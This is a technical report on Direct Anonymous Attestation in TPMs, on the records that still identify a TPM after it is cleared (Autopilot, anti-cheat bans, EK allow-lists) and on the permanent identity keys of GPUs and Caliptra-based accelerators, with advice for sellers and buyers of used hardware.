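The TPM does only the steps that need f or r. TPM2_Commit returns the pseudonym and the first half of the proof, and an ordinary signing command then completes the proof. The host stores the credential, disguises it and assembles the signature. The verifier runs its checks in ordinary software because a TPM cannot verify ECDAA signatures.

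Malware on the host cannot sign without the TPM, but it can easily destroy the owner's anonymity. Camenisch notes that it could add an identifier to every message. Once the owner removes the malware, the scheme protects privacy again.

The Trusted Computing Group expects DAA keys to be used mainly to certify other keys. The bank's server could join once, then create a new AK for each verifier and certify that AK with its DAA key, without going back to the issuer. The TPM leaves the signing key's qualified name out of these certifications, which prevents the leak that would occur with an ordinary AK under the EK.

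DAA hides only the signer. A verifier may still recognise the server if the signed report shows an unusual combination of firmware.

### One pseudonym at each verifier

Suppose the bank's server attests to a payment network and to a software supplier, each of which uses its own name as the basename. The same arithmetic works with small whole numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Say the payment network's name maps to 2 and the supplier's maps to 3. The bank's server has the secret 9, and another company's server has the secret 4.

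| | Payment network | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's server | 2^9 = 512, remainder 6 | 3^9 = 19,683, remainder 18 |
| Other server | 2^4 = 16, remainder 16 | 3^4 = 81, remainder 12 |

The payment network sees 6 whenever the bank's server returns, so it can keep an account for that server or notice unusual activity. If the two verifiers pool their records, they have 6 and 16 from one verifier and 18 and 12 from the other, but they cannot tell which numbers came from the same TPM. With numbers this small, they could find out by trying every possible secret, but a real secret has about 256 bits, which allows too many possibilities to try.

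Anonymity therefore depends on the choice of basename. If both verifiers used the same one, the server would have the same pseudonym at both. The host should refuse a basename that doesn't belong to the verifier it is talking to.

A verifier can also add a date to its basename. If the basename changed each month, the payment network could link the server's visits within a month but not across months. Using a new random basename for every signature would make the signatures unlinkable. Camenisch treats the choice as risk management, because a verifier that can link fewer signatures is less likely to notice abuse.

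### Excluding a stolen or compromised machine

A privacy CA that has kept its records can revoke a stolen server's AK certificates. A DAA issuer can look up the server's EK, but this doesn't tell verifiers which signatures to reject. DAA schemes offer other methods, each with a gap:

| Method | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of leaked secrets | The machine's secret f | A thief who keeps the secret private |
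| List of signatures | A signature known to come from the machine | A machine with no such signature |
| Blocking a pseudonym | The machine's pseudonym at one verifier | The same machine elsewhere, or under a new basename |
| Refusing a new credential | The machine's EK | The machine's current credential |

The first method works when an attacker has published a TPM's secret. For each secret f on a list of published secrets, the verifier calculates Point(1 ‖ basename)^f and rejects the signature if the result equals the pseudonym. This also works on unlinkable signatures, provided the verifier knows the basename. But if a stolen server's TPM is intact, its secret will never appear on the list, because nobody knows it.

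A verifier may suspect that a secret has leaked if one pseudonym appears far too often, since many copies of the secret could be in use. The verifier has to choose the limit itself, and a busy but honest server might exceed it.

Signature lists do not require the secret. They come from Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a variant of DAA that Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li developed and Intel adopted. Each entry contains the basename and pseudonym from a signature that someone has traced to a bad machine. Every other machine must then prove that it did not make that signature. In the version by Camenisch and colleagues, it picks a random number w and calculates

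K = (Point(1 ‖ listed basename)^f / listed pseudonym)^w

If the machine made the listed signature, the fraction cancels and K is the group's neutral element, which the verifier rejects. Otherwise, K looks random and reveals nothing useful about f. The machine also proves that it computed K with the same f as in its new signature.

Attestation takes longer as the list grows, because the TPM has to take part in a separate proof for each entry. If each proof took 200 milliseconds, a list of 1,000 signatures would add more than three minutes to every attestation.

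The owner of a stolen server may also have no signature from it to put on the list. The hosting company could prepare by recording one signature from each server when it joins the group. The company could then identify a stolen server for the list, but so could anyone who copied those records.

An expiry date in the credential helps with all of these gaps. The second scheme in *One TPM to Bind Them All* can include such facts efficiently and lets the machine reveal only some of them. The issuer could refuse to renew a stolen server's credential, and verifiers would reject the server after the expiry date. Many machines should share each expiry date, because a unique date would identify the machine.

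### What happens when the server is sold

If the hosting company created its DAA key under the storage root key, it loses the DAA key when it clears the TPM, and the bank's new key will have different pseudonyms everywhere.

The Trusted Computing Group, however, considers a DAA key most useful as a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy. It wants the TPM to produce the same DAA key "no matter how many owners the TPM has had". After a clear, the bank can re-create the key from the same template. If the scheme uses only the TPM's secret, the bank's server will have the same pseudonym the hosting company had wherever the basename is the same.

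The bank could then inherit the consequences of the hosting company's behaviour. The payment network would treat the bank according to the server's existing pseudonym, whether it had blocked that pseudonym or given it a good reputation. The bank would also be affected if a signature the server made for the hosting company were on a signature list, because the server could not prove that it didn't make that signature.

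Each company could also identify some of the other's signatures. Before the sale, the hosting company could use the TPM to calculate its pseudonyms for a list of well-known verifiers. If one of those verifiers later shared its records, the hosting company could find the bank's entries in them. The bank could find the hosting company's entries by using the TPM to calculate the pseudonym under an old basename and comparing it with old records.

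Under the standard, the bank can break this link by putting a new value in the template's "unique" field. The TPM then produces an unrelated DAA key, and the bank can apply for a new credential. The Trusted Computing Group gives a change of owner as a reason to do this, but warns that a machine barred from the DAA group could use the same method to rejoin.

The issuer can detect the change and reject the application, but it can't determine from the cryptography whether the server has been sold or its old owner wants a clean record. Like a privacy CA, it needs outside evidence of the sale. If it accepts the application, it will know that both keys came from the same TPM but still won't be able to identify either company's signatures.

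Replacing the endorsement seed would also change the DAA key, but the issuer would probably refuse to admit a server without a valid EK certificate.

In the newer schemes, the host contributes to the secret:

f = TPM's secret + host's secret

The host chooses its part at random and stores it outside the TPM. If the hosting company erases the disk, the bank's server gets a new host secret and so new pseudonyms, even if the TPM re-creates its old key. Clearing the TPM may not be enough to remove the seller's DAA identity, so the disk should be erased too. A barred owner could also change the host's part to get new pseudonyms, so the issuer should check the TPM's own public key or the EK when a machine joins.

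### Weaknesses and repairs

Researchers have found several faults in DAA since 2004. *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2008) showed that the original protocol relied too heavily on the host, which let corrupt administrators violate privacy. A later paper by the same researchers, *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, analyses the RSA scheme with ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. It reports a flaw that an attacker could exploit just by watching the messages. It also repairs the protocol and shows that the new version is secure in a model that treats the underlying cryptography as perfect.

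The security definitions were also faulty. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues found in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* that existing models could classify insecure protocols as secure. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016) then found errors in the security proofs of several elliptic-curve schemes in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*. An error in a proof removes the main reason to trust the scheme, even though it doesn't give an attacker a way in.

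*One TPM to Bind Them All* (2017) deals with three problems in the TPM 2.0 commands. The first is that nobody could prove that a host couldn't forge signatures. An earlier proposal solved this by having the TPM add its own nonce to each signature, but a TPM with a hidden back door could then choose nonces that encoded its identity and looked random to anyone who couldn't decode them.

Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2017) found that every DAA protocol proposed until then relied on an honest TPM for its privacy, so a back door in the TPM could undermine it. *One TPM to Bind Them All* fixes this by having the TPM commit to its nonce before the host chooses another, and the signature uses a combination of the two. The host also contributes a share of f and of the proof's random number, which prevents the TPM from marking the signature in other ways.

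The third problem is that TPM2_Commit accepts any curve point P from the host. After completing a signature, the host can calculate P^f:

P^f = (P^s / P^r)^(1/c)

With enough such results, an attacker could find f faster than by a direct attack, which would lower the security of a typical 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85. The attack needs so many queries that, on a slow chip, it mostly just reduces the safety margin.

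The threat to privacy is more practical. An attacker who takes over a host can send the TPM B′ from an old signature and see whether it returns D′. This single query shows whether the TPM made the signature, even if the signature was meant to be unlinkable. A buyer who re-creates the seller's DAA key could run the same test. The proposed repair makes the TPM derive the point from a string, so the host can no longer choose it freely.

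According to the 2017 paper, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the others. The group's 2019 text includes a nonce in each signature, but the TPM alone chooses it, and TPM2_Commit still accepts any point on the curve. So both the hidden channel and the test on old signatures remained possible in that version.

### EPID and the use of DAA

*Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* describes a graphics chip, a TPM or a phone that must prove it is real hardware before a service sends it protected video. By 2017, Intel had built EPID into its chipsets and processors and was recommending it as an industry standard for connected devices. Intel also used a DAA variant in SGX, its system for running programs in protected memory.

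The use of DAA on TPMs is harder to assess. The 2016 paper says that millions of chips implement it, but that figure doesn't measure how many owners use it. Intel could put EPID in its own processors and build services around it, but a TPM owner needs an issuer, verifiers and host software that all support the same scheme. This requirement has probably limited DAA's use.

Current PC TPMs do not have to support DAA. The Trusted Computing Group's PC profile made ECDAA and its special curve optional in version 1.05. They remain optional after the group's August 2026 corrections to the published profile and in the release candidate of version 1.07. ECDAA has also been an optional package in the Common Criteria (2025) security certification requirements for TPMs since 2021. A buyer who wants DAA should check the TPM's list of supported algorithms.

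### Anonymity and quantum computers

A large quantum computer could calculate f from a single pseudonym and its basename. An attacker could then use f to forge signatures and calculate the machine's pseudonyms at every other verifier. Signatures that verifiers store today could lose their anonymity years later, and switching to a new key later would not protect them.

The new PC profile lists no post-quantum anonymous signature scheme to replace DAA. PC TPMs must now support ML-DSA, but it produces ordinary signatures that anyone can link through the public key. An owner who wanted privacy with ML-DSA would again need a privacy CA and separate AKs.

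*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme based on lattices, as ML-DSA is. A group member can authenticate anonymously to a service up to k times, and the group can add and remove members, which earlier lattice schemes of this kind did not allow. The limit could help a service contain abuse of a stolen secret. A TPM version would also have to divide the work between a small chip and a host that the chip cannot trust.

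## Which outside records still identify a TPM after it is cleared?

Clearing a TPM doesn't delete other organisations' records of it. The server's endorsement key (EK) survives the clear, so a service that stored the public EK, or a hash of it, while the hosting company owned the server can still recognise the machine when the bank uses it.

A program on the machine has to send the EK to the service, because a website can't read it through an ordinary browser. That program can be the operating system's set-up software, an attestation agent or possibly a game's anti-cheat program.

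A match with an outside record identifies the machine but not its current owner. A hosting company can use the match to recognize a stolen server even after the thief clears the TPM. But a match can also harm an innocent buyer if a service keeps treating the machine as the seller's property or as a cheater's computer.

### What Windows Autopilot records

Windows Autopilot, Microsoft's set-up system for company PCs, doesn't cover servers, so suppose the hosting company also sells the bank some used laptops. When someone sets up a laptop and connects it to the internet, Windows checks whether an organisation has registered it with Autopilot. If one has, Windows downloads that organisation's settings and shows its sign-in page.

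According to Microsoft's *Registration overview*, a laptop is registered when someone uploads its "hardware hash" and the service links the laptop to a tenant, which is an organisation's account in Microsoft's cloud.

The hardware hash is an encoded list of the machine's attributes rather than a true hash, as Out of Office Hours' *Breaking down the Windows Autopilot hardware hash* (2022) showed by decoding one with a Microsoft tool. The tool's manual, Microsoft's *OA 3.0 Tool*, lists ten fields that Autopilot needs, including a hash of the public EK, the computer's serial number, the disk's serial number and the network card's address. Neither clearing the TPM nor reinstalling Windows should change any of the ten.

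Microsoft doesn't publish the rules Windows Autopilot uses to match a laptop to its record, but it says the service can still recognise a machine with a new hard drive and can't recognise one with a new motherboard. Microsoft's *Windows Autopilot FAQ* also treats a machine with a replaced TPM as a new device, so the endorsement key probably matters a lot in the match. A new endorsement seed might therefore break the match too, but the laptop would lose its factory-certified identity.

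Microsoft may have the EK hash before the first owner receives the laptop. According to Out of Office Hours, manufacturers report every PC they ship with Windows to Microsoft as part of licence activation, and the report includes the hardware hash. A reseller can then register a PC by giving its manufacturer, model and serial number, and Microsoft looks up the rest. Removing an Autopilot registration unlinks the PC from the tenant but presumably leaves the manufacturer's report in place.

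### What the buyer of a registered laptop sees

If the hosting company clears a laptop's TPM and wipes the disk but leaves the registration in place, the laptop will still go through that company's Autopilot set-up. Microsoft confirms this for any registered machine with a supported version of Windows. Dell's *Replacement Hardware Bound to Windows Autopilot* describes customers who see another organisation's sign-in page, and says the problem affects all manufacturers. If the bank tries to register the laptop in its own tenant, it gets error 808, which means the machine belongs to another tenant.

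The lock may be incomplete. Microsoft gives the example of a malicious company that registers someone else's computer. When the user signs in with their own work account, Windows detects that the account and the profile belong to different tenants, ignores the malicious profile and continues with ordinary set-up. A bank employee should be able to get past the hosting company's sign-in page in the same way, though the bank still couldn't register the laptop. A home buyer may not have a work account to do this with.

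An administrator noted on a Microsoft event page posted by Pearl-Angeles that Autopilot locks a machine only while it can reach Microsoft's servers. An organisation can address this with the setting in Microsoft's *TenantLockdown CSP* that makes Windows require a network connection during set-up after a reset. This helps stop a thief or a former employee who keeps a laptop, but it also hinders a buyer whose seller forgot to deregister the machine.

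Some organisations use a self-deploying mode, in which a laptop joins their tenant without anyone signing in. A resold laptop could then join the seller's tenant as soon as the buyer connects it to the internet. According to *Windows Autopilot*, Microsoft's list of changes to the service, the company blocked repeated self-deployment in 2022. Before a machine can self-deploy again, an administrator has to delete its device record or, since late 2023, unblock it by hand. Manufacturers are exempt if they attest that they remove refurbished machines from Autopilot, so buyers of those machines depend on the manufacturer having removed them.

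Two user reports on Microsoft's forum show how the problem can reach individual buyers, although nobody has confirmed the details. *Help with refurbished computer* (Ryan, 2026) describes a refurbished Surface tablet that still seemed to belong to an organisation's tenant. Ryan asked for it to be removed from the tenant but was told to return the tablet, which would have been a reasonable answer if it had been stolen. Microsoft's *Windows Autopilot device locked to deleted tenant* concerns a laptop tied to a tenant that no longer exists, so there is no administrator to ask.

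### Who can remove an Autopilot registration

The buyer cannot delete the registration and has to ask someone who can:

| Who | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's administrators | Remove the laptop from Autopilot and from Intune, Microsoft's device-management service | They need access to the tenant |
| Reseller or manufacturer | Remove the Autopilot registration, if it has access to Microsoft's partner systems | The seller's other records of the laptop remain |
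| Microsoft support | Remove the registration after checking the device's details and proof of purchase | The buyer has to prove ownership |

Microsoft tells organisations to deregister every device from Autopilot when it leaves permanently, including one that leaves for repair. Administrators should delete the device from Intune before Autopilot, because the reverse order can leave it in a state that only Microsoft can fix. Since 2023, they have also been able to remove an Autopilot registration in one step without deleting the Intune record. This step alone is not enough before a sale if the device is still active in Intune, because the organisation continues to manage it.

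A second-hand buyer may find it hard to prove ownership. Dell tells customers to download their invoice from their Dell account and send it to Microsoft, but a second-hand buyer has no such invoice. A receipt from the seller might be enough if it lists the serial number. For Surface computers, Microsoft asks for the tenant ID as well as the serial number and proof of ownership (*Surface Registration Support for Windows Autopilot*). The buyer would probably have to get the tenant ID from the seller.

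### When the motherboard changes owner

A buyer can inherit a Windows Autopilot registration with a replacement motherboard. Getac's *Steps / Guides before repair for device registered with Windows Autopilot* describes how a repair can move a motherboard from one company's computer to another's. If the first company didn't deregister it, the second company's employee sees the first company's sign-in page. The registration stays with the motherboard because most of the identifying details, often including the TPM, are on it.

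The repaired computer, by contrast, no longer matches its owner's registration. Autopilot used to try to re-enrol such a machine automatically, but Microsoft ended this in June 2024. The owner now has to remove the old registration, collect a new hardware hash after the repair and register the computer again. Until then, the owner has lost the protection against theft.

Manufacturers differ on whether they can deregister motherboards. Getac says that manufacturers can't, and Dell's *Deregister Microsoft Autopilot Before Repairing the Motherboard or Replacing the System* says that only whoever registered the device can. But in its article on replacement hardware, updated in April 2026, Dell says that it routinely deregisters boards it replaces under warranty. Dell has probably since gained access that Getac lacks.

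For such repairs, Dell's *Solving the Autopilot Motherboard Repair Challenge* requires only the board's serial number, because Dell can itself check that the computer belongs to the customer. This works only for the board fitted at the factory. If a customer registered a replacement board by uploading its hardware hash, Microsoft has to remove the registration.

### A newer record in the computer's firmware

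In 2026, Microsoft added device association, which stores a record in the computer as well as in the cloud. *Windows 11 26H2 Hits Release Preview* (Paoli, 2026) reports that it requires a physical Windows 11 computer with TPM 2.0. It works with device preparation, a newer version of Autopilot that doesn't need a hardware hash. Administrators had complained that this version didn't stop a departing employee from setting up a company laptop with a personal account.

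Patch My PC's *Windows Autopilot Device Association* traced the process on a test laptop:

1. An administrator exports a file that identifies the laptop and uploads it to Intune.
2. The laptop uses its TPM to prove that it is the machine described in the file. A copy of the file alone is not enough.
3. Microsoft's service returns a signed record containing the tenant's ID, the ID of a key in the TPM and details of the laptop.
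4. Windows stores the record in the computer's main firmware, outside the disk and the TPM.

Reinstalling Windows normally leaves this record in place, and TPM2_Clear doesn't write to that part of the firmware. Whether the record would still work after a clear depends on whether the TPM can re-create the matching key. Patch My PC doesn't report testing this. A seller should therefore remove the association separately.

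To remove the device association, the seller first removes the laptop from active management, then clears the association on the laptop itself, and finally deletes the record in Intune. ITECS's *Windows Autopilot Device Association*, a guide from an IT services firm, warns that deleting the Intune record alone is not enough. If the laptop is still under management when someone clears the association, the management service will try to restore the association at the next check-in. That service may not be Intune, since other providers can request access, according to Microsoft's *Integrate an MDM provider with Windows Autopilot device association* (2026).

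The hosting company has to do this before it ships the laptops. Afterwards it no longer has the machines, and the bank may not have the necessary administrator rights.

### Hardware bans in online games

Game companies have a reason to ban computers as well as accounts. *Vanguard x LoL*, by *League of Legends* maker Riot Games, explains that cheaters use software to build up new accounts cheaply, so one who loses an account can soon return with another. Tom's Hardware's *League of Legends adds unpopular TPM 2.0 requirement* reports that Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, requires an active TPM 2.0 on Windows 11.

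TechSpot's *League of Legends receives controversial Vanguard anti-cheat* reports that Vanguard's TPM requirement lets Riot ban "CPUs" as well as accounts. That report doesn't establish what Riot stores. A ban tied to the endorsement key (EK) would still apply to the next owner after a clear, but one tied to a key in the storage hierarchy would not. Vanguard could also combine the TPM's identity with other hardware details.

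There seems to be no confirmed public case of a second-hand buyer inheriting a ban through a TPM, but the risk is plausible. A buyer who did would have to appeal to Riot, which controls its own ban records. The appeal might be difficult because, according to TechSpot, Riot believes most players who appeal are lying, paid someone else to cheat for them, or have malware that Vanguard detected. The best evidence would probably be a dated receipt showing that the buyer got the computer after the ban.

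A hardware message from Vanguard may indicate a restriction rather than a ban. Riot Games restricts computers whose security settings or motherboard firmware leave openings for cheats that load before Windows. The new owner can lift the restriction by changing the settings or installing an update.

### Lists of endorsement keys for servers

Organisations that attest their own servers often keep a list of EKs to tell their own TPMs from other genuine ones. Keylime, an open-source attestation system for Linux, has a component called the registrar for this. According to documentation from SUSE, a Linux company, the registrar collects each server's attestation key (AK), public EK and EK certificate, and checks that the AK belongs to the EK. It keeps this data in its own database, according to Keylime's manual.

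An operator can also add a separate allow-list of EKs. Comments in a Keylime configuration file from SUSE suggest using a signed list of EK hashes and a script that checks the signature and looks for the server's EK in the list. In May 2026, a change to this file turned off the requirement for an EK certificate. Without that requirement, such a list could be an operator's main evidence that an EK came from a real TPM.

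Windows certificate authorities can keep similar records. When a computer applies for a certificate using TPM attestation, the authority must store a hash of the TPM's EK, according to Microsoft's *3.2.2.6.2.1.2.5 Processing Rules for an Initial Key Attestation Request*. It should also check for the EK in the directories the administrator has set up as lists of accepted keys.

An outdated allow-list is mainly a risk to the seller. If the hosting company leaves the server's EK on its list, the bank's server can still pass that check. Whether the bank could then get a certificate or a secret depends on what else the hosting company's service requires. An outdated block-list harms the buyer. If the hosting company had mistakenly reported the server stolen, any service that used the report could reject the bank.

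Keylime's operator can remove a server with the tenant tool, a management program for adding and removing machines. (In Microsoft's cloud, "tenant" means an account instead.) Each organisation runs its own copy of Keylime, so a buyer has no central body to appeal to. The bank would have to contact the list's operator, and it might not know that the list exists until a service rejects its server.

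If a server is stolen, the hosting company should keep its EK on record but move it from the list of accepted machines to a list of stolen ones. The company will recognise the server only if the server contacts a service that checks that list.

### What the seller and buyer should do

The hosting company should do the following before it clears the TPMs and ships the machines:

1. List each machine's serial number and public EK, and note every service that has enrolled it. The EK is easiest to read while the machine is still running the company's software.
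2. Delete each laptop from Intune and then from Autopilot, and wait until it disappears from the Autopilot list.
3. If a laptop uses device association, clear the association on the laptop itself.
4. Remove the servers from Keylime, certificate authorities' lists and any other allow-lists, and revoke the old AK certificates.
5. Give the buyer an invoice that lists the serial numbers, and the name of someone who can correct a missed registration.

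Before it pays, the bank can check for a leftover Autopilot registration by resetting a laptop, connecting it to the internet and starting the Windows set-up. If another organisation's name appears, the seller still has to get the registration removed. If no name appears, the bank should still try to register the laptop in its own tenant, since error 808 would reveal a registration that the set-up screens didn't show.

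The bank can't check its machines against every private list, so the contract should require the seller to remove leftover registrations after the sale and to take back any machine it cannot release. The buyer of a used gaming PC should install the game and try it before the return period ends. If a lock appears later, the buyer should contact the seller first, then the manufacturer or service operator, with the invoice and serial number ready.

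## What permanent identity does an AI accelerator carry?

Suppose the hosting company also sells the bank a rack of servers with GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common kind of AI accelerator. The bank can clear the TPM in each server, but a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA has its own identity key, which TPM2_Clear doesn't affect. NVIDIA sets this key at the factory, and no later owner can replace it.

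### The key inside an NVIDIA H100

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Before sending any data, the customer needs evidence that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with acceptable firmware.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes where this evidence comes from. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses, which can only be written once. NVIDIA keeps the public key, issues a device identity certificate for it and destroys all other copies of the private key. Buyers have to trust that NVIDIA destroyed those copies, much as they have to trust a TPM manufacturer that injects endorsement seeds.

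An NVIDIA GPU's certificate is harder to lose than a TPM's because a verifier can read it from the GPU or get it from NVIDIA using an identifier built into every chip.

The fused key signs a certificate for an attestation key (AK), which signs the reports about the GPU's firmware. The GPU regenerates its AK at each full reset. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis, reports that the GPU derives the AK from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. The AK therefore stays the same across resets unless that firmware is updated. The fused key never changes, and it certifies each new AK.

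The complete chain has five certificates, each of which vouches for the next:

NVIDIA root → GPU model → provisioner → device identity → AK

The provisioner is the NVIDIA authority that signs certificates for individual chips.

### How a customer checks the GPU

The check normally runs in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the server's operator can't read. It works as follows:

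1. The verifier gets the device identity and AK certificates from the GPU, and the other three from NVIDIA's driver.
2. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, since an attacker who controls the driver could supply a false one. It then checks the signatures.
3. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
4. It sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the AK. The report has 64 measurement records and shows which driver and firmware versions are in use.
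5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and compares the measurements with the expected values.

If everything matches, the customer can allow programs to run on the GPU.

The H100 refuses to run firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. The report is still useful because old firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature, and the customer may want to reject it.

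### NVIDIA's certificate services

The third step uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to ask an issuer whether a certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists three possible answers: good, revoked and unknown. In its example, the answer is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that reuses a saved answer could miss a revocation for up to a day.

The bank should run this check before it pays for the GPUs. A "good" result means that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, but it doesn't show who owns the GPU or whether it is stolen.

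The customer can also send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which does the checks and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that this result includes the expiry date and revocation status of the certificates behind a firmware reference file, and the reason for any revocation. These details can help the customer tell a problem with the reference file from a problem with the GPU.

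Both services give NVIDIA information about individual GPUs. A status request contains the certificate's serial number. The attestation service also stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the device's public key, so nobody can submit the same report twice. Customers can avoid the attestation service by checking reports locally, which Nertney recommends for sites without an internet connection, but their revocation data may then be out of date.

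### Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA kept the same approach in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the GPU, which the chip's root of trust verifies. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the attestation process for one GPU is identical on both generations, so customers can use the same software.

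The chip's start-up process has changed somewhat. The 2025 analysis found signs in NVIDIA's driver that a different security processor can start Blackwell's main management processor. The change doesn't seem to affect what a verifier checks.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation method requires data-centre hardware, so someone renting a consumer Blackwell card can't use it. The method also doesn't show where a GPU is, so a bank that rents GPUs in one country could receive a valid report from a genuine GPU in another.

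The same paper proposes recognising a GPU by small differences in the timing of its memory, combined with evidence of its network location. The method needs no special hardware or manufacturer's key. If the timing pattern is stable enough to identify one chip, it can still identify that chip after the owner deletes its keys.

### How layered identity works

The H100's AK depends on both a permanent secret and the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group has a general scheme for this kind of identity, called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). A DICE device starts with a unique device secret and calculates a new secret for each stage of its firmware:

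next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next firmware))

Each stage measures the next one before starting it, then passes on the new secret but not its own. The device also derives a key pair from each secret and uses each private key to sign the certificate for the next public key.

If an attacker changes one byte of a firmware stage, every secret from that stage onwards is different. The attacker's firmware would get a working key, but the certificate for that key would contain the wrong measurement. A flaw in a late stage can't directly expose the earlier secrets, because reversing an HMAC is impractical. As with firmware-limited EKs, updating the flawed stage gives the device a new key that the attacker can't calculate.

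### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. The slide presentation *Caliptra* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies. According to the version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), Caliptra is committed for use in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products. These could include AI accelerators, but the specification doesn't name any products, so a buyer has to ask whether a particular chip contains Caliptra.

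CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an early draft of the version 2.1 specification, describes how the chip builds its identity when it starts from power-off:

1. The hardware reads an encrypted seed from the fuses, decrypts it to get the unique device secret, and clears the secret from its working registers once it has used it.
2. The first code, which is permanently fixed in the chip, derives the initial device identity (IDevID) key from the device secret. The manufacturer certified this key at the factory.
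3. The same code adds field entropy, random data that an owner can burn into the fuses, and derives the local device identity (LDevID) key. It signs the LDevID certificate with the IDevID key.
4. It mixes the LDevID's secret with a hash of the first replaceable firmware and derives a third key.
5. The first replaceable firmware measures the main Caliptra firmware and derives a fourth key, which can certify further keys for other parts of the chip.

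| Key | What it depends on | What signs its certificate | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | Device secret | The manufacturer's certificate authority | Never |
| LDevID | Device secret and field entropy | IDevID key | When an owner sets field entropy |
| First firmware key | LDevID's secret, first replaceable firmware, debug state and the owner's firmware-signing key | LDevID key | When any of these changes |
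| Main firmware key | The previous secret and the main firmware | First firmware key | When the main firmware or anything before it changes |

The third key depends on the owner's firmware-signing key, so it will change if the bank replaces the hosting company's signing key with its own. The IDevID and LDevID keys will stay the same.

Caliptra also protects the identity during debugging, which can give engineers access to a chip's internal data. If someone unlocks the debug port, the hardware clears its secrets and uses a publicly known test value in place of the device secret. The chip has to be powered off and on again before it can use its real identity.

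Each certificate has two kinds of signature, one made with an elliptic-curve key and one with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. Quantum resistance matters here because the identity can't be replaced and the IDevID certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999.

### How often an owner can change the LDevID

Caliptra has two 16-byte slots for field entropy. Each slot can be written only once, so the LDevID can change at most twice in the chip's life. An owner can leave one or both slots empty, and the chip will still have an LDevID.

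Suppose the hosting company buys an accelerator with Caliptra and fills one slot, then sells it to the bank, which fills the other. Later the bank sells it to a university:

| Owner | Slots filled | LDevID |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company, on delivery | 0 | First key |
| Hosting company, after set-up | 1 | Second key |
| Bank, after set-up | 2 | Third key |
| University | 2 | Still the third key |

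The university gets a working accelerator with the bank's LDevID. If the hosting company had filled both slots, the bank would have received an accelerator with the hosting company's LDevID.

An owner can't empty a used slot and write new entropy into it. A chip maker might provide a way to destroy the old value by burning the remaining bits, but that would leave no room for new entropy. A seller who wants the old value destroyed should ask the chip maker whether that is possible and whether the chip can still attest afterwards.

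The specification is inconsistent about resale. Its introduction to DICE says a new owner is "not burdened with the identity of the previous owner", but a later passage says that a second-hand buyer may be unable to fill any of the slots, and that field entropy is mainly for people who buy new parts. The later passage is more reliable because it accounts for the number of fuses.

A new LDevID doesn't make the chip anonymous. The certificates that Caliptra generates for the LDevID and firmware keys include the manufacturer's serial number for the chip. The LDevID certificate also contains a hash of the IDevID public key. A verifier that had checked the chip at the hosting company could therefore recognise it at the bank.

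### Protection against a stolen device secret

Field entropy mainly defends against theft of the device secret in the supply chain. A factory worker who copies the secret from an accelerator before the hosting company receives it can calculate the IDevID key and use it to certify a false LDevID. The manufacturer's certificate for the IDevID is genuine, so a verifier that relied on it alone would accept reports from the worker's software as if they came from the accelerator.

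The hosting company can prevent this when it first sets up the accelerator:

1. It has the chip burn new entropy into a slot and then restarts it.
2. It reads the new LDevID and records it.
3. From then on, it accepts only reports whose certificates lead back to that LDevID. It rejects any other LDevID, even one with a valid signature from the IDevID key.

Calculating the recorded key requires both the device secret and the new entropy. The worker knows only the secret, so they can't calculate the key.

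The second step is the weak point. If the hosting company reads the LDevID over a network the worker controls, the worker can substitute a false one, and the IDevID signature will look correct. The company needs other evidence that it is communicating with the right chip. A technician could read the key over a direct cable.

The method also doesn't help if an attacker copies the fuses after the owner has set the entropy, for example while the accelerator is away for repair. Caliptra has no general service for revoking an LDevID certificate, so an owner has to keep its own list of accepted LDevIDs or revoke a certificate higher in the chain, which could affect other devices.

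If the bank buys an accelerator with no free slots, it can still get some protection by asking the hosting company which LDevID it recorded. A match would rule out someone who stole only the device secret. The bank would have to trust the hosting company's record, and the hosting company should remove the LDevID from its list after the sale.

### Several identities in one rack

A rack of accelerators contains many other chips with keys. In NVIDIA's GB200 systems, separate switch trays connect the GPUs to one another. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists identities for the tray's management controller, a programmable chip, the CPU's firmware, the switch chips and a TPM.

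Most of these are external roots of trust, small security chips that check and report on the firmware of the component beside them. They send their reports over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating devices inside a computer. The TPM reports on the tray's bootloaders and firmware settings. The management controller that collects the other reports doesn't provide the TPM's, so a verifier has to fetch them separately.

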